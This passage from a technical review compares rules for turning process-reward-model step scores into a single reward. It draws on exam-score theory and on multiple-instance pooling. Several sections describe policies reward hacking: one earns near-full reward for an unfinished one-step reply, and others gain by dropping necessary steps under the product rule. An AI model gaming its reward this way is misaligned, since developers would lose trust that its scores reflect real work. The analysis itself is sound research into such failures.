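How badly the maximum performs depends on the PRM's training objective. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs in several ways and used them to select solutions. With PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, selecting by the maximum gave an average accuracy of 43.4%, compared with 46.7% for the minimum. With PRMs trained to rank steps, both rules gave 47.6%. The ranking objective trains the PRM to score each correct step higher than the correct steps before it, so the highest score may indicate how far a solution got before going wrong.

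### Selection among finished solutions

Each row of the table compares aggregation rules with everything else held fixed. The numbers are the percentage of questions for which the selected solution had the right answer.

| Experiment | Product | Geometric mean | Last step | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, grade-school maths | 89.4 | 89.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Zheng, harder maths | 74.4 | 73.8 | – | – | – | – |
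| Zhang and colleagues, average of 54 settings | 47.0 | – | – | 47.3 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.6 | – | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8 | – | 57.6 | – | – | – |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 23.7 | – | 24.7 | – | – | – |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 | – | 42.1 | – | – | – |

Excluding the maximum, the rules in each row differ by at most one percentage point. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but Zhang and colleagues adopted the minimum for BiPRM because a single error can invalidate a proof. The maximum was the worst of their four rules on average, but it was the best in one of the nine pairings of a PRM base model with a solution-writing model.

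*Grounding the Score* compared the geometric mean with four other rules for selecting among eight solutions to problems with images: the share of steps with a positive reward, a bonus for runs of correct steps, a weighted sum that favors later steps, and the position of the first error. With solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, the geometric mean reached 41.7%, the other rules 39.5% to 41.3%, and a single solution 32.8%. With a 26-billion-parameter model, the geometric mean reached 46.8%, the other rules 44.0% to 46.3%, and a single solution 37.2%. Scoring the steps therefore helped much more than choosing the best rule did. The weighted sum came last among the five rules with both models.

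### Solutions with a missing step

Zheng's main experiment in *StrictPRMBench* tested how the rules respond when a solution lacks a necessary step, which final-answer accuracy does not show. Zheng copied one solution from each pool of 32, deleted a step that the derivation needed without changing the final answer, and replaced another solution in the pool with the edited copy. The PRM scored the copy afresh, and Zheng recorded whether each rule now selected a different solution. The experiment used seven scorers on two maths benchmarks, giving 14 combinations.

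The product changed its selection more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The average gap between the product and the minimum was 10.1 points, and between the product and the last step it was 12.7. In some cases, the edited copy had replaced the solution that one of the rules originally selected, which would force a change. Without those cases, the gap between the product and the geometric mean was almost the same, at 9.9 points.

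The formulas help explain the result. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step that scores s divides the product by s, which raises it whenever s is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if that step was the single lowest. The last-step score changes only if the deleted step was the last. In Zheng's example, a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product by 43% and the geometric mean by 5%.

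In practice, a PRM may also lower the other scores when a step is missing. In all 14 combinations, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. The scorers therefore seem to detect some omissions, but Zheng matched necessary and redundant deletions across different questions, so other differences between the questions could contribute.

On grade-school maths, the gap between the product and the geometric mean was 26.7 points for a small general reward model that Zheng adapted to score steps, but only 0.7 points for a PRM from the Qwen family. After the exclusions, the product changed the Qwen PRM's selection on 12 of 397 grade-school questions, and the geometric mean changed it on 7. On the harder benchmark, the counts were 17 and 11 of 302 questions. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06 and 0.07).

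Human reviewers also compared the solutions that the rules selected. Of 200 disagreements chosen from the deletion experiment, most reviewers preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. In a separate review of unedited pools, most reviewers had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. The product's weakness is therefore easy to see when someone adds an incomplete solution to the pool, but seems to matter much less in ordinary pools.

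### Why training can enlarge the differences

A policy in training can start to produce outputs that ordinary pools rarely contain, whereas best-of-N can only choose from what the model already writes. If the model skips a necessary step in one of every 10,000 solutions, even a rule that always prefers such solutions can select one from only about 0.3% of pools of 32.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If skipping the step earns a slightly higher reward and each update raises the odds of skipping it by 5%, the policy would skip it in about 63% of solutions after 200 updates. The 5% is illustrative, but the example shows how a preference too rare to affect a selection test can come to dominate training.

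The rules also create different incentives once the policy can adapt. If every step scores 0.95, cutting a solution from forty steps to ten multiplies the product by 4.7 but leaves the geometric mean, the last-step score and the maximum unchanged. A policy trained on the product can therefore gain by omitting or merging steps. Zheng did not train a policy and does not claim that this happens in practice.

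None of these rules reliably prevents a policy from stopping too soon. Gadetsky and colleagues' policy earned a reward of 0.99 for an unfinished, single-step reply. With only one step, the product, geometric mean, last step and maximum all equal that step's score. A complete solution with eight steps at 0.97 would score 0.97 under the last three rules and 0.78 under the product, so all four would prefer the unfinished reply, the product by the widest margin.

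Some evidence from training fits this argument. In Zhang and colleagues' selection tests, the mean and the minimum differed by only 0.1 points. When Fan, Pu and colleagues used these two rules as training rewards for medical questions, accuracy differed by 9.4 points. The gaps are not directly comparable because the subjects and PRMs were different, but they show that rules with almost equal performance in selection can produce very different policies.

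Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar contrast between two PRMs. When selecting among eight solutions, the PRM trained on human labels reached an average accuracy of 60.0%, and the one trained without them reached 60.1%. But when each was used as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the PRM trained on human labels led to reward hacking. A best-of-N test can therefore fail to distinguish a reward that remains usable throughout training from one that fails almost immediately. Because both PRMs used the same aggregation rule, the contrast does not show which rule is safest.

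## What test theory says about composite scores

Exam boards had to combine part scores long before reward models existed. Psychometricians, who study how to build test scores and what those scores measure, call the combined score a composite. They worked out how much each part influences the composite, how errors in the parts carry over to it, and how different pass rules affect real candidates.

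### Assigned and effective weight

A weighted sum C = w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n has assigned weights w_i, which the designer chooses. A component's effective weight is the share of the variation in C that it supplies. Psychometricians measure variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance of two scores measures how far they rise and fall together. Since the variance of C is its covariance with itself, it splits into one term per component:

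Var(C) = w_1·Cov(s_1, C) + … + w_n·Cov(s_n, C)

Dividing each term by the total gives

effective weight of component i = w_i·Cov(s_i, C) / Var(C)

These shares add up to 1. A criterion that every output satisfies has an effective weight of zero, whatever its assigned weight, because it does not distinguish between outputs. Fan and colleagues use "effective weight" for a different quantity, which does not depend on how often outputs succeed.

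Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, analyzes a test with 100 multiple-choice questions, which supply 60% of the available points, and four longer questions marked out of 10, which supply 40%. The multiple-choice part accounts for 58% of the variance that comes from real differences between candidates, close to its assigned weight, but only 32% of the variance that comes from measurement error. The four longer questions account for the other 68% of the error variance. Similarly, a criterion that the judge scores erratically can account for much of the noise in a reward even if its assigned weight is modest.

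When components correlate, the formula splits the covariance between any two of them equally, which is a convention. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

### A rare harm among ordinary criteria

Suppose a rubric has 20 yes/no criteria with equal weights. The policy satisfies each of the first 19 half the time. The last requires that the answer contain no harmful advice, and the policy violates it 1% of the time. All 20 are independent.

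A yes/no score that equals 1 with probability p has a variance of p·(1 − p). This is 0.25 for each ordinary criterion and 0.0099 for the harm criterion. With a weight of 1 on each,

Var(C) = 19 × 0.25 + 0.0099 ≈ 4.76

The harm criterion has an assigned weight of 5% but contributes 0.0099/4.76, or about 0.2%, of the variance. Each ordinary criterion contributes 5.3%. If the components are independent, each one's variance contribution grows with the square of its weight, so the harm criterion matches an ordinary one when w² × 0.0099 = 0.25, which gives a weight of about five.

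The calculation does not show that five is the right weight. If one piece of harmful advice does no more damage than one missed criterion, harm explains little of the difference in quality between outputs, and 0.2% is accurate. The low figure is a problem when the designer considers harmful advice much more serious than a missed criterion.

Effective weights also depend on the policy. If training raises the success rate on the 19 ordinary criteria from 50% to 95%, their variances shrink and the harm criterion's effective weight rises to 1.1%, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

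Harmful outputs can also satisfy more of the ordinary criteria than harmless ones. The covariance between the harm criterion and the total equals 0.0099 times the difference in average total between harmless and harmful outputs. If harmful outputs satisfy one more ordinary criterion on average, the two averages are equal and the harm criterion's effective weight is zero. If they satisfy two more, the effective weight is negative, and outputs with higher rewards are more likely to be harmful. Long answers could produce this pattern because they have room to satisfy more criteria and to contain more mistakes.

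### What rarity does to group-relative training

In a GRPO group of eight, the chance that at least one output contains the harm is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, the harm criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect any advantage. An ordinary criterion separates the outputs in 99.2% of groups.

When a group contains the harm, usually only one output has it. That output loses one point, but totals on the ordinary criteria have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The table gives approximate results for a group of eight with one harmful output.

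| Weight on the harm criterion | Effective weight | Average advantage of the harmful output | Chance that its advantage is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | −0.4 | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | −1.7 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 57% | −2.6 | 0% |

With equal weights, training makes the harmful output more likely in about a third of these groups. A weight of five nearly eliminates this. Raising the weight further has less effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the harmful output increases. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −√7, or about −2.65. A weight of 25 brings the harmful output's advantage close to this limit, but it also shrinks the differences between the advantages of the seven harmless outputs to less than a third of their size under a weight of five. The weight does not affect how many groups contain the harmful output, but group size does, raising the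 share from 7.7% for groups of eight to 47% for groups of 64.

A rare harm still incurs its full assigned penalty weight each time it occurs, so averaged over enough groups, training pushes against it. But its rarity deprives the policy of a reliable ranking of the few harmful outputs and a strong signal to learn from.

As a simple model of the policy, suppose that training adjusts the log-odds of each behavior, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the behavior's probability. A language model's output probabilities respond to updates in roughly this way. A small change in the log-odds then changes the expected reward at a rate of w·p·(1 − p), the weight times the variance. With equal weights, this rate is about 25 times smaller for the harm than for an ordinary criterion. A weight of five gives the harm the same effective weight as an ordinary criterion, but matching the ordinary criterion's learning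 signal would take a weight of about 25. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel part of the effect of the larger weight.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences instead of random error. A score with a reliability of 1 contains no random error. If r_i is the reliability of component i and the errors are independent, the reliability of a weighted composite is

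r_C = 1 − [w_1²·Var(s_1)·(1 − r_1) + … + w_n²·Var(s_n)·(1 − r_n)] / Var(C)

The numerator is the error the components contribute. In Brennan's example, the multiple-choice part has a reliability of 0.938 and the longer questions have 0.793. The composite's reliability is 0.935, slightly lower than that of the multiple-choice part alone. An exam board might still include the longer questions because they test something the multiple-choice questions do not.

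Composites are usually more reliable than their parts. *Composite Scores*, a chapter in the textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, explains that a composite becomes more reliable as its components become more reliable and more correlated. Correlation helps because it increases the variance of the total without adding error. Twenty equally weighted components with equal variances and reliabilities of 0.5 have a composite reliability of 0.5 if they are independent, but 0.93 if each pair has a correlation of 0.3.

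A composite score can be highly reliable even if it fails to measure a rare component. In the rubric with the rare harm, suppose the judge's verdicts on the 19 ordinary criteria each have a reliability of 0.9. The reliability of the total is 0.900 if the judge detects the harm perfectly, and 0.898 if it flags 1% of outputs at random, which makes its verdicts on harm uninformative. A developer who checked the reward by scoring every output twice would see almost the same agreement in both cases. To find the failure, the developer has to test the judge on known examples of the harm.

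### AND, OR and MEAN rules in schools

American schools often use several measures to choose pupils for gifted programs, and the rule for combining those measures affects who gets in. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared three rules. The AND rule requires a pupil to reach the cutoff on every measure, the OR rule on at least one, and the MEAN rule on average. The researchers examined how many pupils each rule selects, how much those pupils differ in ability, and how accurate the decisions are. They also simulated the complex system that Georgia requires. The OR rule selected far more pupils than the AND rule, and the pupils it selected varied more in academic readiness.

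The difference in numbers depends on how strongly the measures correlate. The table shows the share of pupils selected for three normally distributed measures, each with a cutoff that 10% of pupils reach. MEAN applies the same cutoff to the average of the three standardized scores.

| Correlation between measures | AND | MEAN | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 27.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.5% |
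| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, OR selects about nine times as many pupils as AND. It also produces a more mixed group, because a pupil can qualify with one high score and two low ones. A cutoff that suits one rule can be far too strict or too lenient for another, so a fair comparison has to adjust the cutoffs so that each rule selects the same number of pupils.

Long, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs*, applied 16 rules to data on 40,981 pupils in seven school districts. The rules combined ability tests, achievement tests and teacher ratings, and some mixed AND with OR. They also varied the cutoff and compared pupils with either their school or their whole district. None of the resulting systems selected pupils of color or pupils from low-income families in proportion to their numbers. Long and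 colleagues explain that these groups had lower average scores on all three kinds of measure, and no combining rule can remove a difference that all its components share. Likewise, if a judge underrates plain wording on every criterion of a rubric, no rule for combining the criterion scores can remove that bias.

### Pass rules in medical exams

Medical exams show how measurement error affects conjunctive rules. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 students at Heidelberg University who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75. From the scores, they estimated how many students truly met the standard in all three subjects and how many the exams would misclassify.

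They estimated that 2.3% of students were below the standard in at least one subject. Requiring a pass in every exam caught 82% of these students at the first attempt, but it failed 3.5% of the competent students, compared with at most 2% for any single exam. Because far more students were competent than not, only 36% of those who failed were really below the standard. The researchers attribute this to the low failure rate. When few students fall short, most of them score close to the pass mark, where small errors change the outcome.

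Möltner and colleagues qualify the common objection that the least reliable component determines the result of a conjunctive rule. Their combined decision scored 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, which was almost as high as the best single exam. However, the combined rule made more wrong decisions in total than any one exam.

Students could retake each exam twice. They needed only one pass in three attempts at each subject, which adds an OR rule to the AND rule. If students' knowledge did not change between attempts, retakes would reduce false failures to 0.2% of competent students, but 53% of those below the standard would eventually pass.

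Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits* recommends at most two further attempts and argues that few unsafe doctors would pass by resitting compared with the number who pass wrongly the first time. But in the Heidelberg estimates, students below the standard who passed made up 0.4% of all students after the first attempt and 1.2% after resits, so resits added about twice as many wrong passes as the first attempt. These estimates assume that nobody learns between attempts, whereas Health Education England expects candidates to improve through further training.

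Best-of-N selection resembles a series of resits. Suppose a noisy judge that requires every part to pass has a 17% chance of passing a flawed output, about the rate at which substandard students passed on their first attempt at Heidelberg. If a model writes eight outputs with the same flaw and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than three quarters.

Many medical exams require candidates to meet a separate minimum as well as reach a passing total. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* observes that examiners tend to favor such partly compensatory rules. The practical part of a licensing exam run by the UK's General Medical Council has 16 short tests called stations. To pass, candidates need a high enough total score and must also pass a minimum number of stations, which limits how far a few excellent performances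 can make up for many poor ones.

Until January 2024, candidates had to pass at least 10 stations, however hard the stations were. The exam board now plots candidates' total scores against the number of stations they passed, fits a line, and reads off how many stations a candidate exactly at the pass mark would typically pass. It rounds this number up, usually to 9 or 10. Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, compared the two rules using the results of 32,234 candidates.

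| Outcome | Fixed minimum | Adjusted minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Fail on the number of stations only | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Fail on the total score only | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Fail on both | 27.3% | 24.8% |

The adjusted minimum was usually equal to the old one or one station lower, but it changed the result for 1,529 candidates, nearly all from fail to pass. The exact threshold can therefore matter a great deal even when the type of rule stays the same. Homer has no independent measure of which candidates were competent, so the figures do not show how many of the decisions were correct.

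Adding a minimum sometimes doesn't change how many candidates pass. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* found that nine of 13 trainees passed a simulated surgery exam on total score alone, and the same number passed when they had to pass at least half the stations. A lenient minimum rarely affects the outcome when candidates with good totals also do reasonably well at most stations.

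### The case for equal weights

An old argument in psychology is that the exact weights in a composite score seldom matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways to predict how professors would later rate psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the professors' ratings. A regression on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Weighting the three predictors equally reached 0.48, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.39.

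Equal weights do well partly because they cannot fit the noise in a small sample. Dawes estimates that regression needs at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor to outperform them. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, regression predicted the diagnosis better than equal weights (0.46 against 0.34).

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculates how much predictive accuracy is lost when equal weights replace the best ones. He assumes k uncorrelated predictors, each rescaled to a variance of 1, with best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing a predictor's best weight with 0.5 loses a share of the outcome's variance equal to the squared difference between the two weights. That squared difference averages 1/48, so the expected loss across all predictors is k/48. Wainer's published figure is k/96 because the calculation omits a factor of two.

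The theorem covers fewer cases than it seems to. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, points out that its conditions can hold for at most three predictors. The squared weights of uncorrelated predictors cannot add up to more than 1, and here they average more than 0.25 each. Rozeboom instead derives an approximate formula for how closely a weighted total follows an unweighted one:

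squared correlation ≈ 1 / (1 + v²·(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. α measures how consistently the components vary together, and it rises with their number and their correlations. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria with equal variances, one with a weight of 10 and the rest with a weight of 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the weighted and unweighted totals have a correlation of 0.59. If the average correlation between criteria is only about 0.3, α is 0.9 and the correlation between the totals rises to 0.92. Rozeboom warns that the formula describes typical weights and that unfavorable weights can produce a much lower correlation between the totals.

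The parts of a school test are usually strongly correlated. In *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) reweighted the multiple-choice, short-answer and longer questions of an Ontario maths test, using ratios from 3:3:4 to 1:1:8. The reweighted totals correlated at 0.97 to 1.00 with the unweighted ones. This may help explain why new weights did not fix the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. If most of about 30 criteria reward the same thorough answers, many sets of weights will produce similar rankings.

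The argument fails when components work against each other, as detail and brevity often do. Dawes notes that the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, and that such agreement generally holds as long as the components do not correlate negatively. With equal variances, the correlation between the two totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

where r is the correlation between X and Y. This gives 0.93 when r is 0.5, 0.50 when r is −0.5, and zero when r is −0.8. With strongly opposed criteria, the weights can decide the ranking.

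Dawes and Wainer both weight predictors equally only after dividing each one by its standard deviation. In the rubric with the rare harm, this would give the harm criterion about five times the weight of an ordinary one. A rubric that adds yes/no verdicts is therefore not the equal-weights model they defend. But Wainer also advises against using predictors with very small coefficients, which could remove the harm criterion altogether. That advice makes sense for predicting an average outcome, since a rare event explains little of the variation, but not when the rare event is what the developer most wants to prevent.

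Standardizing does not correct for duplicate criteria. Dawes describes how Denver chose a new police bullet by giving equal weight to its stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Experts' ratings of the two risks were almost perfectly correlated. If the two risk ratings were identical and independent of stopping power, they would together account for four fifths of the variation in the total score, not the two thirds their weights imply. A rubric has the same problem when two of its criteria measure the same quality.

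### Where the analogy breaks

The exam board generally sets the number of items, and a blank answer earns nothing. Under these conditions, a longer exam is usually more reliable. A policy, however, decides how many steps, sentences or claims the judge will score. More segments can still average out the judge's noise, but padding also raises the score, so a longer output can receive a higher and more reliable score without being better.

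A minimum number of passes therefore does not transfer directly to segments. Requiring candidates to pass 9 of 16 stations works because the exam board sets the number of stations. A policy that had to pass nine segments could meet the requirement by writing forty easy ones. If the developer required the same proportion of passes instead, adding easy segments would let the policy fail more of the others. Rubric criteria are closer to exam stations, since the policy cannot add to them.

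Exam boards also change their questions, but a policy may be scored by the same judge throughout training and can learn that judge's particular errors. Criteria that correlate positively before training on a composite may stop doing so once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy some of them. Developers who rely on equal weights or a measured effective weight therefore need to recalculate the variances and correlations as the policy changes.

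## Learning segment scores from labels on the whole output

Labels on whole outputs are much easier to collect than labels on segments. A program can check thousands of final answers, but finding the first wrong step in a proof usually takes a person. Developers therefore often train a segment scorer from whole-output labels alone. The aggregation rule then determines how much each label changes each segment's score.

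### Bags and instances

Multiple-instance learning calls each labelled group a bag and each of its members an instance. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) gives the example of cancer, which a single malignant cell is enough to indicate. Every instance in a negative bag is therefore known to be negative, but in a positive bag we know only that at least one instance is positive.

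When the goal is to find faults, "positive" means faulty. Let p_i = 1 − s_i be the scorer's estimate of the probability that segment i is faulty, and let P be the combined estimate for the whole output. The most direct way to apply the standard assumption is to set P to the highest p_i, which is equivalent to taking the minimum of the quality scores s_i.

The assumption fits a label such as "contains a false claim", but not an output that fails because two of its sentences contradict each other, since either sentence could be fine on its own.

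### Why averaging fails when faults are rare

Suppose half of all outputs are faulty, and each faulty output has one faulty segment out of 20. A perfect scorer gives that segment 1 and every other segment 0. Mean pooling then gives each faulty output a predicted fault probability P of only 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is −log P for a faulty output and −log(1 − P) for a sound one, so the perfect scorer has an average loss of 1.50. A useless scorer that gives every segment 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so minimizing the loss favors it over the perfect one.

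If sound segments look the same in both kinds of output, mean pooling has its lowest loss when faulty segments score 1 and sound ones score 0.47. This scorer still ranks the faulty segment first, but its loss is 0.67, barely below the useless scorer's, so noise in the training data can easily hide the difference. More generally, if a share ρ of the segments in each faulty output are faulty, the best score for sound segments is

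(1 − 2ρ) / (2 − 2ρ)

This reaches zero only when half the segments in a faulty output are faulty. Under max pooling, the perfect scorer has a loss of zero no matter how rare the faults are.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) studies the same problem in detecting false statements from a language model's internal features. Fujikawa and Sato prove a minimum amount by which averaging weakens the training signal. If each feature is active on 5% of an answer's tokens, the gradient under mean pooling is at most one twentieth as large as under max pooling, provided that the token with the strongest activation also has the largest internal state. The advantage was smaller in practice, where their max-pooling detector sometimes beat mean pooling on long answers and sometimes only tied with it. The detector combines features before scoring the answer, so it does not rate individual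 tokens.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) scores individual tokens and trains on the k highest-scoring tokens in each answer. This lets the detector learn from several tokens per label without the other tokens diluting the signal.

### Gradients in a bag of four

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, derive the gradients of common pooling rules. Two of the rules are weighted averages that give more weight to higher scores. Linear softmax weights each score by itself:

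P = (p_1² + … + p_n²) / (p_1 + … + p_n)

∂P/∂p_i = (2p_i − P) / (p_1 + … + p_n)

Exponential softmax is the exponentially weighted mean, here with more weight on high fault probabilities. Wang, Li and Metze use a temperature of 1.

Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of a solution fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows P and each step's marginal effect on it.

| Pooling rule | P | Each step at 0.1 | Step at 0.2 | Step at 0.6 |
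|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Max | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear softmax | 0.42 | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Exponential softmax, T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Exponential softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.59 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 1.10 |

Training multiplies each row by a common factor, 1/P if the solution is faulty and −1/(1 − P) if it is sound. In a faulty solution, this raises scores with a positive effect and lowers scores with a negative effect.

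Suppose the solution is faulty and only the last step is wrong. Mean pooling raises the scores of the three sound steps as much as the score of the wrong one. Max pooling raises only the wrong step's score, which is correct here. But if the step at 0.2 were also wrong, it would get no training signal, and if the step at 0.6 were sound, training would wrongly raise its score further.

Linear softmax raises scores that are already above P/2, which is 0.21 here, and lowers the rest. This separates the wrong step from the sound ones faster than the other rules do, but it depends on the scorer's first guesses being roughly right. In a sound solution, the updates reverse, so the lowest scores initially rise towards P/2. Wang, Li and Metze argue that P keeps falling, so all the scores eventually approach zero.

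Training with exponential softmax at a temperature of 1 raises every segment score in a faulty solution, and raises high scores more. At a lower temperature T, it lowers any score that is more than T below the combined score P.

Another option, noisy-or pooling, treats the segments as independent and computes the probability that at least one is faulty:

P = 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n)

This rule matches the standard assumption well, but an earlier study by Wang et al. found that it did not work for locating sounds. One likely reason is that many low scores can together satisfy a positive label. Twenty segments that each score 0.1 give a P of 0.88, even though no segment stands out.

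### A test on sound recordings

Sound recordings allow a direct test of segment scores, because people can mark exactly when a sound occurs. Wang, Li and Metze trained networks on 50,030 ten-second recordings whose labels stated only which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds were present. They tested the networks on 488 recordings with marked times. F1 again combines precision and recall. The last two columns are counts of one-second segments.

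| Pooling rule | F1 for presence | F1 for location | Missed seconds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 35.4 | 3,154 | 1,253 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 41.3 | 2,246 | 3,758 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 43.7 | 2,528 | 2,187 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 42.8 | 2,239 | 3,437 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 40.1 | 2,434 | 3,309 |

The errors are what the gradients would lead us to expect. Max pooling trains only one moment per recording and misses many of the others, while mean pooling raises the scores of silent moments and causes the most false alarms. Linear softmax located sounds best, but mean pooling was best at detecting whether a sound was present. A developer who checked only whole-recording accuracy would therefore have chosen mean pooling, which produced 72% more false alarms than linear softmax.

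Attention pooling learns a separate weight for each moment. When a sound is absent, the network can lower P by moving weight to moments that already have low scores, which leaves high scores elsewhere as false alarms.

The counts also show that a sound was present for about seven of the ten seconds on average. One bad sentence takes up a much smaller share of a long answer, so this test was fairly easy for averaging. With a larger network and about two million training recordings, mean pooling had a slightly higher F1 for location than linear softmax (46.8 against 45.4). But the error rate, which is the total number of mistakes divided by the number of seconds with sound, was 101.8% for mean pooling and 78.9% for linear softmax.

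### Reasoning steps as a bag of prefixes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies this approach to process reward models. Each solution is a bag, and its instances are prefixes: the first step, the first two steps, and so on. A prefix is faulty if any step in it is wrong, so every prefix that includes the first error is faulty. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4, seven of its ten prefixes are faulty. Using prefixes therefore makes positive (faulty) instances much more common than judging each step separately would.

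It also creates a shortcut. The last prefix is the whole solution, so its label always matches the bag's, and a scorer can satisfy max pooling by judging only that prefix and giving all the others zero. This happened when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with max pooling. Across 1,024 wrong solutions, the model's average fault probability stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. Its ability to locate errors improved early in training and then collapsed.

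Their remedy is exponential softmax with an adjustable temperature, which they call the softmax-weighted sum. The table shows P for the ten-step solution under a perfect scorer and under one that flags only the last prefix. The solution is faulty, so a higher P means a lower loss.

| Pooling rule | Perfect scorer | Last prefix only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, T = 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
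| Softmax-weighted sum, T = 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, T = 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 |
| Max | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the shortcut raises the loss substantially. At 0.1 it barely raises the loss, and under max pooling it doesn't raise it at all. The drawback of a high temperature is that even the perfect scorer has some loss, which training can reduce by raising the scores of sound prefixes in wrong solutions.

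The researchers prove that if the temperature is low enough, the scorer with the lowest expected loss labels every prefix correctly, except possibly prefixes that never occur. They also prove that as a scorer's loss approaches this minimum, the scorer approaches the correct labels.

Both results assume a limit on how much more often any set of sound prefixes appears in wrong solutions than in right ones. If a sound prefix appeared only in wrong solutions, outcome labels could not distinguish it from an error, and the guarantee would fail.

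The theorems describe the best scorer given unlimited data, which training may not find. They also do not cover every temperature. Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common, all have ten steps, and the wrong ones fail only at the last step. At a temperature of 1, giving sound prefixes a score slightly above zero lowers the loss, so the perfect scorer does not minimize it.

The researchers treat the softmax weights as constants when computing gradients, so each prefix's effect on P is its weight, which is never negative. If the weights are not held constant, low scores in a faulty solution can fall further and high ones rise faster, so an early wrong guess can reinforce itself. Holding them constant raised the average F1 for locating errors from 62.5 to 64.3 in one comparison. So the downward push on low scores, which helped explain why linear softmax worked well for sounds, did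 not help here.

### How well the scorer finds errors

For the main test, the researchers trained scorers on the 445,000 solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset, using only whether each final answer was correct as the label. They evaluated the scorers on ProcessBench, where F1 combines the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error with the share of sound solutions it accepts. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

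| Method | How it assigns credit to steps | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted sum | Mostly to the prefixes with the highest fault probability | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| PQM | By ranking steps around an estimated first error | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| ImplicitPRM | Equally, by adding up step scores | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | By sampling completions from each step | 27.8 | 21.8 |

ImplicitPRM also learns from outcome labels alone but computes its scores differently, so the gap does not come only from the pooling rule. The lead over PQM on the 7B model is also less secure than the lead over ImplicitPRM on the 3B model. The researchers chose the temperature using the step labels of one of the four problem sets. On the other three, the 7B lead averages only 1.0 points, while the 3B lead averages 6.2.

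The method still performs poorly on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the 7B scorer accepted 86.1% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 15.4% of flawed ones. The method's advantage was smaller for selecting solutions. Averaged over three solution-writing models and three pool sizes, 55.2% of its selections on MATH-500 were correct, compared with 54.2% for the next best scorer.

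A second experiment tested pooling more cleanly. The researchers took 30,000 solutions with human step labels, replaced those labels with a single label for whether each solution contained an error, and trained Qwen3-4B with several pooling rules. The softmax-weighted sum at a temperature of 0.2 reached an average F1 of 64.3, which was higher than mean or attention pooling and close to the score of a model trained on all the step labels.

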